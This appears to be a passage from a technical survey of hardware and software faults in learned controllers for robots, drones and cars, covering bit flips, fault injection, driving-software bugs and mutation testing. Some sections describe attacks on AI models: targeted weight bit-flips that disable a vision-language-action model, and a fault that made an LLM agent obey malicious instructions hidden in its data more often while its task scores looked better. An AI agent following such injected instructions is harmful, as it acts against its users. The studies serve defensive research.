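They then tested the real robot on picking up an object from the ground and placing it on a table. Each cell shows how many times in 20 trials the robot stayed upright, then how many times it completed the task.

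| Table height | Weakened motor | Dead motor | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20 / 19 | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 |
| 75 cm | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 | 17 / 14 |
| 90 cm | 19 / 16 | 16 / 13 | 14 / 9 |

The policy had trained only with weakened and dead motors, so the locked joint was new to it. At 90 centimetres, the robot had to tilt sharply upwards. Zhong and colleagues attribute the low completion rate with a locked joint to the posture network, which limited the tilt to keep the robot from falling. Giving up the task to stay upright is a safety decision that would not have been necessary without the fault.

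Caution also slightly reduces performance when the fault is mild. With a rear hip motor at 10% of its strength, the simulated robot stayed up in 96.2% of trials with the posture adjustment and 96.5% without it, and the adjustment slightly reduced the space it could reach. A designer therefore has to know something about the likely faults to choose a good response. Unsafe decisions and faults can reasonably be studied separately when the hardware can correct the fault, but not when the policy or its fallback has to operate with the fault present.

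### Separate conferences and journals

Researchers in dependable computing and machine learning also tend to publish in different places, which may keep each group from learning what the other knows. Askarpour and colleagues, who come closest to measuring this, searched selected conferences and journals from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant papers. They counted 36 on the safety of systems that contain machine learning and 74 on using machine learning to analyse safety.

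Their breakdown lists 19 papers on the safety of learned components in machine-learning venues, 15 in safety venues and 7 in software-engineering venues, so it does not show machine-learning researchers ignoring safety altogether. The counts add up to 41 rather than 36, so they are best treated as approximate. The gap was clearer in transport research. Askarpour and colleagues found no such papers in six years of one major conference on intelligent vehicles, and only a couple in another on intelligent transport.

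The survey provides little information about computing faults in particular. Its search selected titles containing words such as "safety", "assurance" or "risk", so it could easily have missed a paper about bit flips in neural networks, and its venues included no chip design conferences. The idea that separate publication has slowed work on faults in learned controllers is therefore plausible but largely untested.

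A problem can receive little attention because the relevant research communities are separate, but that does not justify leaving it unsolved. Ideas can also cross between fields. In the work on broken motors, for example, Zhang and colleagues' multiplier for weak joints follows a model from fault-tolerant control, an older branch of engineering. The model was probably easier to adopt because it fits into a Markov decision process with a single multiplication.

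## What hardware faults do to learned controllers

Most of what researchers know about how hardware faults affect learned controllers comes from fault injection, in which they introduce a fault on purpose and watch what the controller does. These experiments estimate how often a fault leads to bad behaviour. Evidence of how often faults occur comes instead from data centres and aircraft.

### Flipped and stuck bits

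Researchers can usually inject faults in software, without damaging a chip, by changing one of a policy's weights and letting the program continue. They imitate a transient fault by flipping a bit in the weight, and a permanent fault by holding a bit at 0 or 1, which changes the weight only if the bit should have had the other value.

Small controllers often store each weight as a signed 8-bit integer. In the usual format, two's complement, the top bit is worth −128 and the other seven are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the number 3 is 00000011. Flipping the lowest bit gives 00000010, which is 2. Flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3, or −125. A top bit stuck at 1 has the same effect, while a top bit stuck at 0 leaves 3 unchanged.

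The program multiplies each integer by a scale factor to recover the weight. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the largest weight in each row of the network corresponds to 127. If that largest weight is 0.5, flipping the top bit turns a weight of about 0.012 into −0.49. This is a big error, but a single flip can never change the integer by more than 128. The floating-point weight in the earlier example had no such limit, and one flip took it from 0.5 to $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

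Researchers usually report the amount of damage as a bit error rate, but the same rate can harm some networks more than others. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) compares two earlier studies of image classifiers. Accuracy fell sharply at one wrong bit in ten million in one study, but began to fall only above one in 100,000 in the other. Huang and colleagues judge both results correct and attribute the difference mainly to how each team converted its numbers to integers. A format's top bit is worth more when the format covers a wider range of values, so doubling the range doubles the typical error from a random flip.

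### A grid world and a simulated drone

In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) carried out what they believed was the first comprehensive study of hardware faults in reinforcement learning. They began with a grid world, in which an agent moves one square at a time towards a goal and must avoid trap squares. The agent learns a value $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and it takes the action with the highest value. One version of the agent kept these values in a table, and another computed them with a neural network. The researchers repeated each fault injection 1,000 times.

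The harm depended heavily on how long the fault lasted. When a bit flip corrupted a value only during a single step's read, the agent reached the goal about as often as it did without the fault. One wrong move sends the agent to a neighbouring square, and it can usually find its way from there. A flip that stayed in memory for the whole run did much more harm because the agent kept reading the same wrong value.

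Bits stuck at 1 hurt the neural network far more than bits stuck at 0. Its weights contained about seven times as many 0s as 1s, so sticking a random bit at 1 changes the stored number about 88% of the time, while sticking it at 0 changes the number only about 12% of the time. Changing a 0 to a 1 also tends to turn a small weight into a large one. The two kinds of fault had similar effects on the table.

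This result may depend on how the computer stores negative numbers. In two's complement, −3 is 11111101, and a top bit stuck at 0 turns it into 125. Bits stuck at 0 could therefore do as much harm as bits stuck at 1 in a network with many small negative weights stored in that format.

In the second test, a simulated drone with a camera flew through indoor spaces with no destination, choosing among 25 actions. Wan and colleagues ran 100 flights for each case and measured the average distance the drone flew before it hit something.

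Bit flips in the camera image did little harm, because each affected only one frame, and neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Flips in the values passed between layers did more harm, and flips in the weights did the most. A convolutional layer applies the same weights across the whole image, so one wrong weight corrupts many outputs. Permanent faults in the values passed between layers made the flight fail completely.

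The first two layers tolerated errors best. Each ends with a step that sets negative values to zero and a step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, and both can discard an error. Later layers had less of this filtering. The last layer was the most vulnerable because its outputs directly determine the drone's action, so no later step can remove an error.

Wan and colleagues also compared three 16-bit formats, with 4, 7 and 10 bits for the whole-number part of each weight. The highest of those bits is worth 8, 64 and 512 respectively. All three formats gave equally good flights when there were no faults, but the one with the narrowest range tolerated faults best, as one would expect from Huang and colleagues' analysis.

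### Faults while the policy is learning

A controller that keeps learning after deployment can also suffer a fault during training, and the damage may outlast the fault. In the grid world, a few flipped bits early in training had almost no effect on the final policy. In a handful of cases the policy was even better, perhaps because the errors made the agent try squares it would otherwise have ignored. The same faults did more damage near the end of training, because the agent had already learned more and had less time to relearn what it lost.

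With enough extra training after a burst of flips, the neural network and the table both went back to reaching the goal more than 95% of the time, but the table needed about twice as many episodes.

The agent can learn to work around permanent faults. If a bit stuck at 0 corrupts the value of a square on its usual path, the agent gradually learns a route that avoids that square. The trained policy may work well, but it differs from the one that fault-free hardware would have produced. This adaptation has limits. The neural network tolerated up to 0.7% of its bits stuck at 0, but training failed with only 0.2% stuck at 1, and further training brought no obvious improvement.

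Wan and colleagues blame too little exploration late in training, when the agent mostly repeats what has worked before and so seldom discovers that a fault has made another route better. They had the agent monitor its reward and go back to trying random actions whenever the reward dropped suddenly. This made nearly all the temporary faults in roughly the first 800 of 1,000 episodes harmless, but the improvement for permanent faults was only about 10%.

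### Training for bit errors

If a policy can adapt to a fault it meets in training, designers can add faults to the training deliberately. *BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023) did this for small drones, more to save energy than to prevent accidents. A processor that runs at a lower voltage uses less power and needs a lighter heat sink, so the drone can fly faster and further, but errors start to appear in the processor's memory. These errors stay in the same memory cells while the voltage is low, and the faulty cells differ from chip to chip.

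BERRY begins with the ordinary method for training such a network. For each recorded step, the algorithm compares the network's estimate with a target $y$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\theta^-$ is a slightly older copy of the weights $\theta$. The algorithm then finds the direction $\Delta$ in which to change the weights so as to shrink the squared difference between $Q(s,a;\theta)$ and $y$. BERRY does all this twice, once with the correct weights and once with random bit errors in both $\theta$ and $\theta^-$, which gives a second direction $\tilde\Delta$. The update uses both:

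$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(\Delta + \tilde\Delta)$$

The step size is $\alpha$. Keeping the first direction matters because the policy also has to work on a chip that makes no mistakes.

The simulated drone had to reach a destination without hitting an obstacle. For each error rate, Wan and colleagues averaged the results over 500 random patterns of faulty bits.

| Share of wrong bits | Success with ordinary training | Success with BERRY |
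|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

The policy takes up 1.1 megabytes, so at an error rate of 0.5%, about 44,000 of its bits are wrong. The drone still arrives in 79% of trials, but its failure rate has risen from 11% to 21%, which is too high for a vehicle that carries people.

Training on random faults also helps less than training on the actual ones. On a different simulated drone at a lower voltage, a policy trained on random fault patterns succeeded in 63.8% of trials. After 6,000 more training steps on the faulty chip, success rose to 84.8%, close to the 85.2% of a drone at normal voltage. But every drone then needs its own training and its own weights, and a new fault may not match the pattern its policy learned.

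### Why the planner fails before the controller

Newer robots often use two networks. A language model, the planner, breaks a request into subtasks, and a smaller network trained by reinforcement learning, the controller, picks each movement. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into both networks of JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft. Its planner has about 7.9 billion weights and its controller 61 million. A typical job, such as making an iron sword, takes 5 to 20 subtasks of several hundred steps each.

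Xie and colleagues assumed the memory was protected, so they flipped bits in the results of the networks' multiplications instead of in stored weights. The planner's success rate fell sharply when about 2 bits in 100 million were wrong. The controller tolerated error rates up to about 1 in 10,000, which is 5,000 times as high.

The difference is partly due to how often each network runs. The planner runs once and the controller then follows its instructions for hundreds of steps, so one corrupted instruction can make the agent do something useless for a long time. JARVIS-1 runs the planner again only if a subtask is still unfinished after 600 steps. The controller makes a new decision at every step, so it can correct a bad movement with the next one. Often several movements would work equally well, so a movement changed by a fault may still be a good one.

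Large language models, such as the planner, tend to produce a few internal values that are much larger than the rest, while the controller's values are more even. After certain layers, the network normalises its values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. An error in one of these layers can shift the mean enough to distort every normalised value. One injected fault moved the planner's mean from 5.36 to 9.93, so a value of 6 went from slightly above average to far below it. A comparable fault in the controller moved the standard deviation only from 7.05 to 7.21.

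Two further results support this explanation. In the planner, the layers just before a normalisation step were noticeably more fragile than the others, while the controller's layers differed little in fragility. The planner also withstood errors much better after Xie and colleagues transformed its weights to spread out the large values without changing what the network computes.

Some of the 5,000-fold gap may be due to size. The planner does about 52 times as much arithmetic per call as the controller, so the same error rate probably produces more wrong results per call. The other explanations would still have to account for most of the gap.

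The controller's tolerance for errors also depended on what it was doing. While the agent wandered in search of trees, errors mostly made it take a slightly different path. Once it started chopping, it had to strike the same block repeatedly, and errors could stop it from finishing. A single error rate for a whole task therefore averages over these differences.

### Many harmless flips and a few harmful ones

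Other robots use one large network, called a vision-language-action model, that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Gao and colleagues tested several of these models with 8-bit weights, mainly to find out what an attacker could do.

Random bit flips in a model's weights had little effect. On one set of simulated tasks, a model succeeded in 88% of 50 trials with correct weights and in 80% with 300 random flips, a difference small enough to be chance. A handful of flips chosen to do the most damage cut its success to zero. Another test used a real robot arm and a different model, with weights altered to imitate 100 flips. The arm completed 14 of 20 trials with correct weights, 16 of 20 with random flips and none with chosen flips.

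Three hundred flips are very few for a network of this size. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights has 56 billion bits, so the error rate was about 5 in a billion. That is below the rate at which the planner in JARVIS-1 began to fail, and roughly a million times below the 0.5% in the BERRY experiments. The result shows that most individual flips are harmless, but it provides little evidence of how such a model would perform on a chip with frequent errors.

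The chosen flips matter even without an attacker, because a random fault can also hit a sensitive bit, though this is unlikely. Gao and colleagues found the damaging bits concentrated in a few layers. In one model, most were in the earliest layer of the language network and in the final part that produces the movements. This only partly matches the simulated drone's controller, whose last layer was the most vulnerable but whose first layers were the most tolerant. Averages over random flips can hide these few dangerous bits, especially when a team runs only a few dozen trials.

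In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied language models that operate software tools. About 4,300 of their 6,814 runs included a fault, which they introduced by flipping two bits of one randomly selected weight. On a set of smart-home tasks, the share of correct answers fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%.

Agents running on two of the three models recovered from about a quarter of their badly formed commands, either by detecting that nothing had happened or by checking the command against the tool's instructions. They never recovered when a fault made the model repeat one word fragment until it hit its length limit. The hardest errors to detect were well-formed commands with wrong content, such as a wrong number.

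Rubey and colleagues then took a single fault that had made an agent obey malicious instructions hidden in its data, and ran the damaged model on the whole set of tasks. The attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31% without the fault. The model also completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, up from 56%, so it would have looked slightly improved to anyone judging it by task score alone.

### Searching for the dangerous moment

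Faults that are dangerous only at certain moments are hard to find by chance. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, encountered this problem in two complete driving systems, one from NVIDIA and one from Baidu. Both use neural networks to perceive the road and conventional software to smooth the steering and acceleration, so they rely less on learning than the drone policies do.

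Jha and colleagues first injected about 5,000 random faults over several weeks of simulated driving. None caused a hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of something ahead or leaving the lane. In the NVIDIA system, 1.9% of the faults in the graphics processor silently changed a command to the car, and about 7% made the software crash or hang. The researchers expected a real car to have backup systems to handle the crashes and hangs.

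The silent errors did no harm for several reasons. The driving system takes in new sensor readings several times a second, so a correct command soon replaces a wrong one. Several sensors observe the same objects, and the smoothing software damps sudden changes. Most of the time, nothing is close enough to hit. Hazards appeared only when Jha and colleagues corrupted many frames in a row. In one run, they held the accelerator command at its maximum for 30 consecutive frames, about four seconds, and the car no longer had time to stop.

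Zero hazards in 5,000 attempts doesn't mean that single faults are safe. It is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. To find the exceptions, Jha and colleagues needed a way to tell in advance which moments were dangerous, and they used a margin of safety:

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the car can travel before it hits something, and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it needs to stop. The search looks for faults $f$ that turn a positive margin into a negative one:

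$$F_{\text{crit}} = \{\, f : \delta > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \hat\delta_{\text{do}(f)} \le 0 \,\}$$

The term $\hat\delta_{\text{do}(f)}$ is the predicted margin just after the fault. The prediction comes from a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the car's measurements, plans and commands influence one another, trained on simulated drives with and without faults. The network runs much faster than the simulator, so it can check every moment of a drive.

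In one example, the car is accelerating gently at 33.5 m/s when another vehicle starts to move into its lane, and the margin shrinks from 20 metres to 2. A fault at that instant raises the accelerator command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car then cannot stop in time, even with its strongest planned braking. The same fault a few seconds earlier would probably have had no noticeable effect.

The search covered three simulated drives with the Baidu system, each 2,400 frames long. With 41 types of fault per frame, each drive had 98,400 possible faults. The model selected 561 across the three drives, and 460 of them, or 82%, caused a hazard when the team tried them in the simulator. All 561 fell in 68 of the 7,200 frames. One drive, with no other vehicle in the car's lane, had none.

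Jha and colleagues claim a 3,690-fold speed-up over simulating every fault. They compare the four hours their search took with the 615 days it would take to simulate all 98,400 faults in one drive, at nine minutes each. (They also mention 272 days for an exhaustive search, without explaining the difference.) But the four hours leave out the 54 hours they then spent simulating the selected faults, and the search covered three drives instead of one. With both corrections, their method was about 760 times as fast as simulating every fault, which is still a great improvement.

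The random injections are also an imperfect comparison for the search. If 460 of the 295,200 possible faults were dangerous, 5,000 random picks from the same list should have included about eight. The random injections produced none, probably because many of them were milder. At least 2,400 were flips inside the graphics processor, most of which never affected the car's commands, whereas the search set whole outputs to extreme values, such as full acceleration or an obstacle that vanishes. The experiment therefore shows that some moments are far more dangerous than others, but not how often a flipped bit would produce an error as bad as those the search tried.

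### From experiments to a risk

The driving study is unusual because it measured something close to harm, while the others mostly counted completed tasks. In the Minecraft study, for example, a failure means that the agent ended up without a sword. The BERRY results don't separate collisions from other failed flights, and even a flight counted as successful can have a problem. At one of the lower voltages, the drone still reached its destination in 79% of trials, but it flew an average of 18 metres to get there instead of 15, and a detour like that could take a real drone somewhere it should not be.

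The error models are also simpler than real hardware. Most teams give every bit the same chance of being wrong, but in real arithmetic circuits at low voltage, the high bits fail more often because they take longest to compute. Xie and colleagues repeated part of their study with a more realistic pattern and saw much the same trend. The BERRY policy also tolerated errors from a real chip whose faulty cells lined up in columns. Both checks covered only chips at low voltage, not particle strikes or ageing.

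Nearly all the machines were simulated, and in every study the researchers produced the faults in software. Jha and colleagues point out that they flipped bits directly in values that a program was using. Many physical faults disappear in the circuitry before they reach such values, so these tests overstate the share of physical faults that cause problems.

Even a perfect injection experiment would estimate only $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{fault})$, the chance that a fault leads to harm. The other number in the earlier formula for harm, $P(\text{fault})$, has to be estimated from hardware in use.

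### How often processors give wrong answers

The best published figures come from companies with very large data centres, where even rare faults turn up regularly. *Cores that don't count*, a 2021 paper from Google, reported a few processor cores per several thousand machines that silently computed wrong results. Alibaba's researchers tested more than a million processors and reported in 2023 that about 3.6 in 10,000 could corrupt data. Most were presumably defective chips that make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, rather than healthy ones struck by a particle.

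Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 16,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most large networks. Its 2024 paper on the models attributes six unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training to silent data corruption, or roughly one per 3.5 million chip-hours. The true rate is probably higher, because an unnoticed error would not have interrupted training.

These figures do not transfer directly to cars. Alibaba counted faulty processors, not wrong results per hour, and a chip in a data centre has steadier power and cooling than one in a car. The figures do show that the error rates in the BERRY experiments apply to a different situation, where designers lower the voltage on purpose. At normal voltage, a controller is much more likely to encounter one wrong value than 44,000 wrong bits, so single-fault studies such as those of Jha and Rubey are a better guide.

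### The JetBlue A320

Such faults can affect the controls of a certified aircraft. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital.

On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft needed a modification. The European Union's aviation safety agency identified a malfunction in one of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons as a possible contributing factor, and ordered airlines to act before the next flight. Most of the aircraft needed an earlier version of the software, and some needed different hardware.

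The explanation is open to dispute. Clive Dyer, who studies space weather at the University of Surrey, said solar radiation had been unremarkable that day and suggested a cosmic ray from outside the solar system instead. Either could flip a bit, and such a strike leaves no visible damage, so investigators may have to infer it from the computer's behaviour and the lack of a better explanation.

The A320's flight-control computer is a conventional controller with no trained policy, so the event is not evidence that learned controllers are especially fragile. The remedy was to return to an older version of the software, which cannot reduce the radiation at cruising altitude. If radiation was the cause, the older version must be better at keeping a corrupted value from reaching the elevators, which lowers $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{fault})$ and leaves $P(\text{fault})$ unchanged.

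## Software faults in and around the policy

A hardware fault can corrupt a correct program, but a program can also contain mistakes from the start. In a learned controller, these mistakes can arise during training or in the software that later runs the policy.

### From the simulator to the trained weights

Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues read 329 answered Stack Overflow questions and 432 closed GitHub issues for *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021). They found 27 faults specific to reinforcement learning and sorted them into 11 types. The total is small partly because they excluded ordinary coding errors and bugs in the toolkits themselves. They then surveyed 19 developers and researchers, and at least 37% had encountered each type.

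Several types involve the code that connects the policy to its simulated environment. A program may fail to advance the simulation, reset it after a trip, or detect that a trip has ended. Failing to detect the end of a trip can teach a policy to crash. The drone training described earlier moves the network's estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. After a crash there is no next state, so the target should be the reward alone. Suppose the reward for a crash is −50 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the program misses the end of the trip, it may use the first state of the next trip as the next state. If that state has a value of 60, the target becomes $-50 + 0.99 \times 60 = 9.4$, and training treats the crash as mildly good. A different mistake, the reversed reward sign in the language-model experiment, also trained the model towards the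 wrong goal.

Faults can also lie in the simulator. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a test in which a simulated car left its path and ended up in a building. The driving software, Autoware, had kept steering further left as the car drifted, but the simulator, CARLA, did not apply those commands properly. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) examined 885 bugs from 80 projects on robots controlled by AI models in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*. They classed 230 as simulation bugs, including 168 in which the simulator modelled the physics incompletely.

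Mistakes in the learning algorithm often involve only a few lines of code. In one of Nikanjam and colleagues' examples, a developer's program for training a network to balance a pole on a cart always took the action the network rated highest. Without exploring others, it stalled at a mediocre reward. The accepted fix added random actions, with a probability that halves every 30 episodes. Of the 19 survey respondents, 89% had encountered this fault, and 63% called it both serious and hard to fix.

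All these faults cause policy failures that count as nominal under the recurrence test. Later faults do not change the trained weights, but they change how the car uses them.

### From the trained weights to the brakes

Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers and often convert the network to 8-bit integers for the car, a step called quantisation. They choose a scale for each set of values, typically by running the network on sample data and noting the range. Suppose the samples come from smooth traffic, where the closing speed never exceeds 5 m/s. A scale of 0.04 m/s per step covers that range, because the largest integer, 127, stands for 5.08 m/s. If the car later approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s, the converted network still receives a closing speed of 5.08 m/s. At a gap of 40 metres, the policy acts as though impact were almost eight seconds away instead of two.

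A compiler then translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, merging and reordering operations to save time. *NNSmith* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested compilers and inference libraries by generating random valid networks and comparing their outputs before and after translation. It found 72 new bugs in four widely used packages, and the maintainers had confirmed 58 of them by publication. Such comparisons have to allow for harmless rounding differences, so they can miss small errors.

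The policy depends on the car's other programs for fresh and correctly labelled data. When the car is closing at 20 m/s, a distance reading that arrives half a second late overstates the gap by 10 metres. Programmers write checks for old data, but the checks can also be wrong. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a faulty check that compared the age of two messages. Because of one wrong variable name, when the perception message was too old, the program deleted the signals from an external source and kept the outdated perception signals.

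Configuration files hold settings that engineers can adjust without rewriting the program, such as speed limits and timeouts. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) collects 33 reproducible defects in a widely used robot navigation program, 18 of which concern settings that can change while the robot runs. In one, the program checked a divisor at startup but not after later changes, so setting it to zero made the program divide by zero. Tuzikov chose defects that he could reproduce in simulation, so 18 in 33 is not an estimate of how common such faults are.

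Updates can break a working controller because its parts have to match. If new sensor software reports speed in kilometres per hour but the old weights were trained on metres per second, both parts work as their developers intended, yet the policy treats every speed as 3.6 times its true value.

### Which bugs move the car and which stop the program

The best counts of how bugs affect a vehicle come from two driving systems with public code, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) searched 16,851 commits (recorded code changes) and the discussions around them. Two researchers independently labelled each candidate fix with a cause and a symptom, then settled their differences. The study identified 499 bugs. Of these, 140 directly affected driving, for instance speed control, lane keeping or the planned path. Another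 53 crashed a program, three made one hang, and 81 prevented the software from building.

The causes differ sharply in their effects. The table adds up Garcia and colleagues' counts for the main groups.

| Cause | Bugs | Affected driving | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | 139 | 70 | 12 |
| Wrong or missing condition | 50 | 26 | 9 |
| Wrong value assigned to a variable | 47 | 17 | 5 |
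| Wrong calculation | 29 | 14 | 1 |
| Memory or concurrency error | 21 | 2 | 14 |
| Wrong configuration | 136 | 5 | 13 |

Concurrency errors, in which programs running at the same time interfere with one another, mostly stopped the software, as did memory errors. Mistakes in logic and arithmetic mostly let the software run but made the vehicle drive badly. Of the 136 configuration errors, 79 prevented the software from building, so they could not reach a vehicle.

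Liao and colleagues found much the same split in robots. Memory, concurrency and data-structure errors led to 68 crashes or hangs but only six collisions or unexpected movements. Wrongly assigned values led to 43 collisions or unexpected movements and 29 crashes or hangs. Some of the collisions happened only in simulation.

A program crash isn't necessarily the safer outcome. Garcia and colleagues note that the reports rarely show whether a crashed program would have left the car stationary or still accelerating. That depends on the fallback, which a bug report about one component seldom describes. Only five of the 499 reports explicitly described a safety or security problem, although many of the 140 driving bugs were probably dangerous.

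All these counts cover only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. A software crash is obvious, but slightly late braking may go unnoticed, so the true share of bugs that affect motion is probably higher. Apollo and Autoware also use conventional code for much of their planning, so their bugs are better evidence about the software around a policy than about a policy that picks the acceleration itself.

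Later studies suggest that this surrounding software deserves the attention. Chen and colleagues examined 1,331 fixes made in Apollo and Autoware up to November 2023. Path planning accounted for 22.9% of the fixes they labelled, errors in how data moved through the system for 13.6%, and configuration for 7.3%. They included only fixes that changed a single file, so the figures leave out mistakes spread over several components. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that Tang and colleagues classified 235 bugs in openpilot, a driver-assistance system built around a neural network. The largest group, 31.48%, was in the code that connects openpilot to different car models.

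### Why these bugs are hard to see

A bug in ordinary software often produces a recognisably wrong answer. A learning program can hide a bug by learning to compensate for it, much as the grid-world agent learned a route around a stuck bit.

Suppose the simulator reports every gap 5 metres too short. The policy learns that a reading of 10 metres leaves 15 metres in which to stop, and it earns as much reward as it would with correct readings. No test in that simulator will reveal the mistake. In a real car with a correct sensor, the same reading leaves only 10 metres, so the policy brakes too late.

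Even when a bug lowers the reward, developers can mistake its effect for bad luck, because two training runs of the same program can produce very different policies by chance. One participant in Nikanjam and colleagues' survey complained that performance varied greatly from one random seed to another.

Telling a bug from noise can take many training runs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose correct code earns an average reward of 100, the standard deviation between runs is 20, and a bug lowers the average by 10. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is $20\sqrt{2/5} \approx 12.6$, which is larger than the drop. A team would need about 63 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. If each run took six hours, as training the traffic-smoothing controller did, 126 runs one after another would take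 a month.

Nikanjam and colleagues built DRLinter, a checker that inspects a program's code for 11 types of fault without training anything. On 21 faulty programs, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. However, the researchers had planted faults in most of those programs, and the checker handles only one family of learning algorithms.

A fault can also stay hidden until a second one appears. In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) planted faults in the conventional navigation code of a simulated robot and asked AI coding agents to repair it. One fault made the robot steer back towards its route ten times too weakly. Another deleted a limit that slowed the robot while it turned. The missing limit alone caused no failures, because a robot that turns quickly doesn't need it. The weak steering alone made the robot fail six of 21 test missions, and both faults together made it fail 16.

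The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 repaired the steering but left the limit missing, and its repair passed every test. Across 50 tasks with two faults each, it produced 49 repairs that passed, but only 17 of them removed both faults. This was partly because the model lacked information, since the documentation did not give the correct values for 18 of the 32 faults left behind, all of which were settings. Faults in protective code are especially likely to remain after the tests pass, because a speed limit or an emergency stop does nothing until something else has gone wrong.

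Tests can also miss faults that don't show up in the data they record. Tuzikov wrote 11 fake repairs that suppressed a symptom without fixing its cause, and all of them passed his simulation tests. Comparing statistics across several runs caught four of the fakes without rejecting any of five genuine repairs. A looser threshold caught seven but rejected one genuine repair. If a fake and a genuine repair produce identical measurements, no rule based on those measurements can separate them, so the tester has to measure something else.

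### Mutation testing

Since tests can miss so much, developers need a way to test the tests. Mutation testing does this by planting faults deliberately and counting how many the tests notice. With ordinary software, the tester changes a line and runs the tests once. For reinforcement learning, the procedure has to allow for randomness:

1. The tester makes a small change to the training program, such as removing the random actions or ignoring the end of a trip. The changed program is called a mutant.
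2. The tester trains several policies with the original program and several with the mutant, using different random seeds.
3. Every policy runs through the same test scenarios.
4. A statistical test compares the two groups. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the tests have "killed" the mutant.
5. The tester repeats this for many mutants. The mutation score is the share that the tests killed.

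If a set of driving scenarios kills 30 of 40 mutants, its mutation score is 75%. The ten surviving mutants are more useful than the score because each is a known fault that the scenarios failed to reveal.

*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) based its mutations on published lists of faults. It found that the definition of "killed" affects which mutants count, so scores from different tools are not directly comparable. *muPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) also based its mutations on real faults, and its scores could be used to distinguish strong test generators from weak ones.

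A high score shows that the tests can detect the kinds of fault that were planted, but not that the original program is correct, because the mutants are judged against that program. If the simulator reports every gap as 5 metres too short, the error affects the original and the mutants alike, so comparing them does not reveal it. Zampetti (2022), who extended Garcia and colleagues' categories to other software-controlled machines, warns that general-purpose mutations may miss faults in sensors and their interfaces.

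Some wrong edits that pass the tests are harmless. Dan made wrong edits to correctly repaired robots, and the tests accepted 132 of them. Of these, 130 either changed nothing the robot used or left it still meeting every stated requirement. The other two left the robot spinning in place after it reached its goal, which the tests missed because they checked only its forward speed.

The terminology in this literature can mislead. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, uses "functional fault" for an action that leads to an unsafe state, such as running a red light. Under Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' definitions, that would usually be a nominal failure.

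### Why a second copy does not help

A second computer protects well against a particle strike, because the same bit is unlikely to flip in both. It does not help with software faults such as the reversed reward sign, because both computers would produce the same wrong answer. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and found none that focused on defending against this kind of common-cause failure.

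An old proposal is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. The vote is most useful if the versions fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance that the others fail. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

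Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced only about 126 such inputs, which is strong evidence that the failures were not independent. Some students had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can fail on a computer with limited precision. Different mistakes also tended to cause failures on the same difficult inputs.

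Voting among different versions still improved reliability. The average version failed about 700 times in a million, while a vote among three versions picked at random would have failed about 37 times, roughly a 19-fold improvement. An engineer who assumed independent failures would have expected the vote to fail about once in a million, an improvement of several hundred times.

### Differently trained networks

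Policies trained from different random seeds differ in nearly every weight but share the same simulator, reward and compiler, so a vote among them can miss a fault in any of these. For example, two policies that trained with the shortened gaps will both brake too late. Voting is still attractive because training a second network is much cheaper than hiring a second team.

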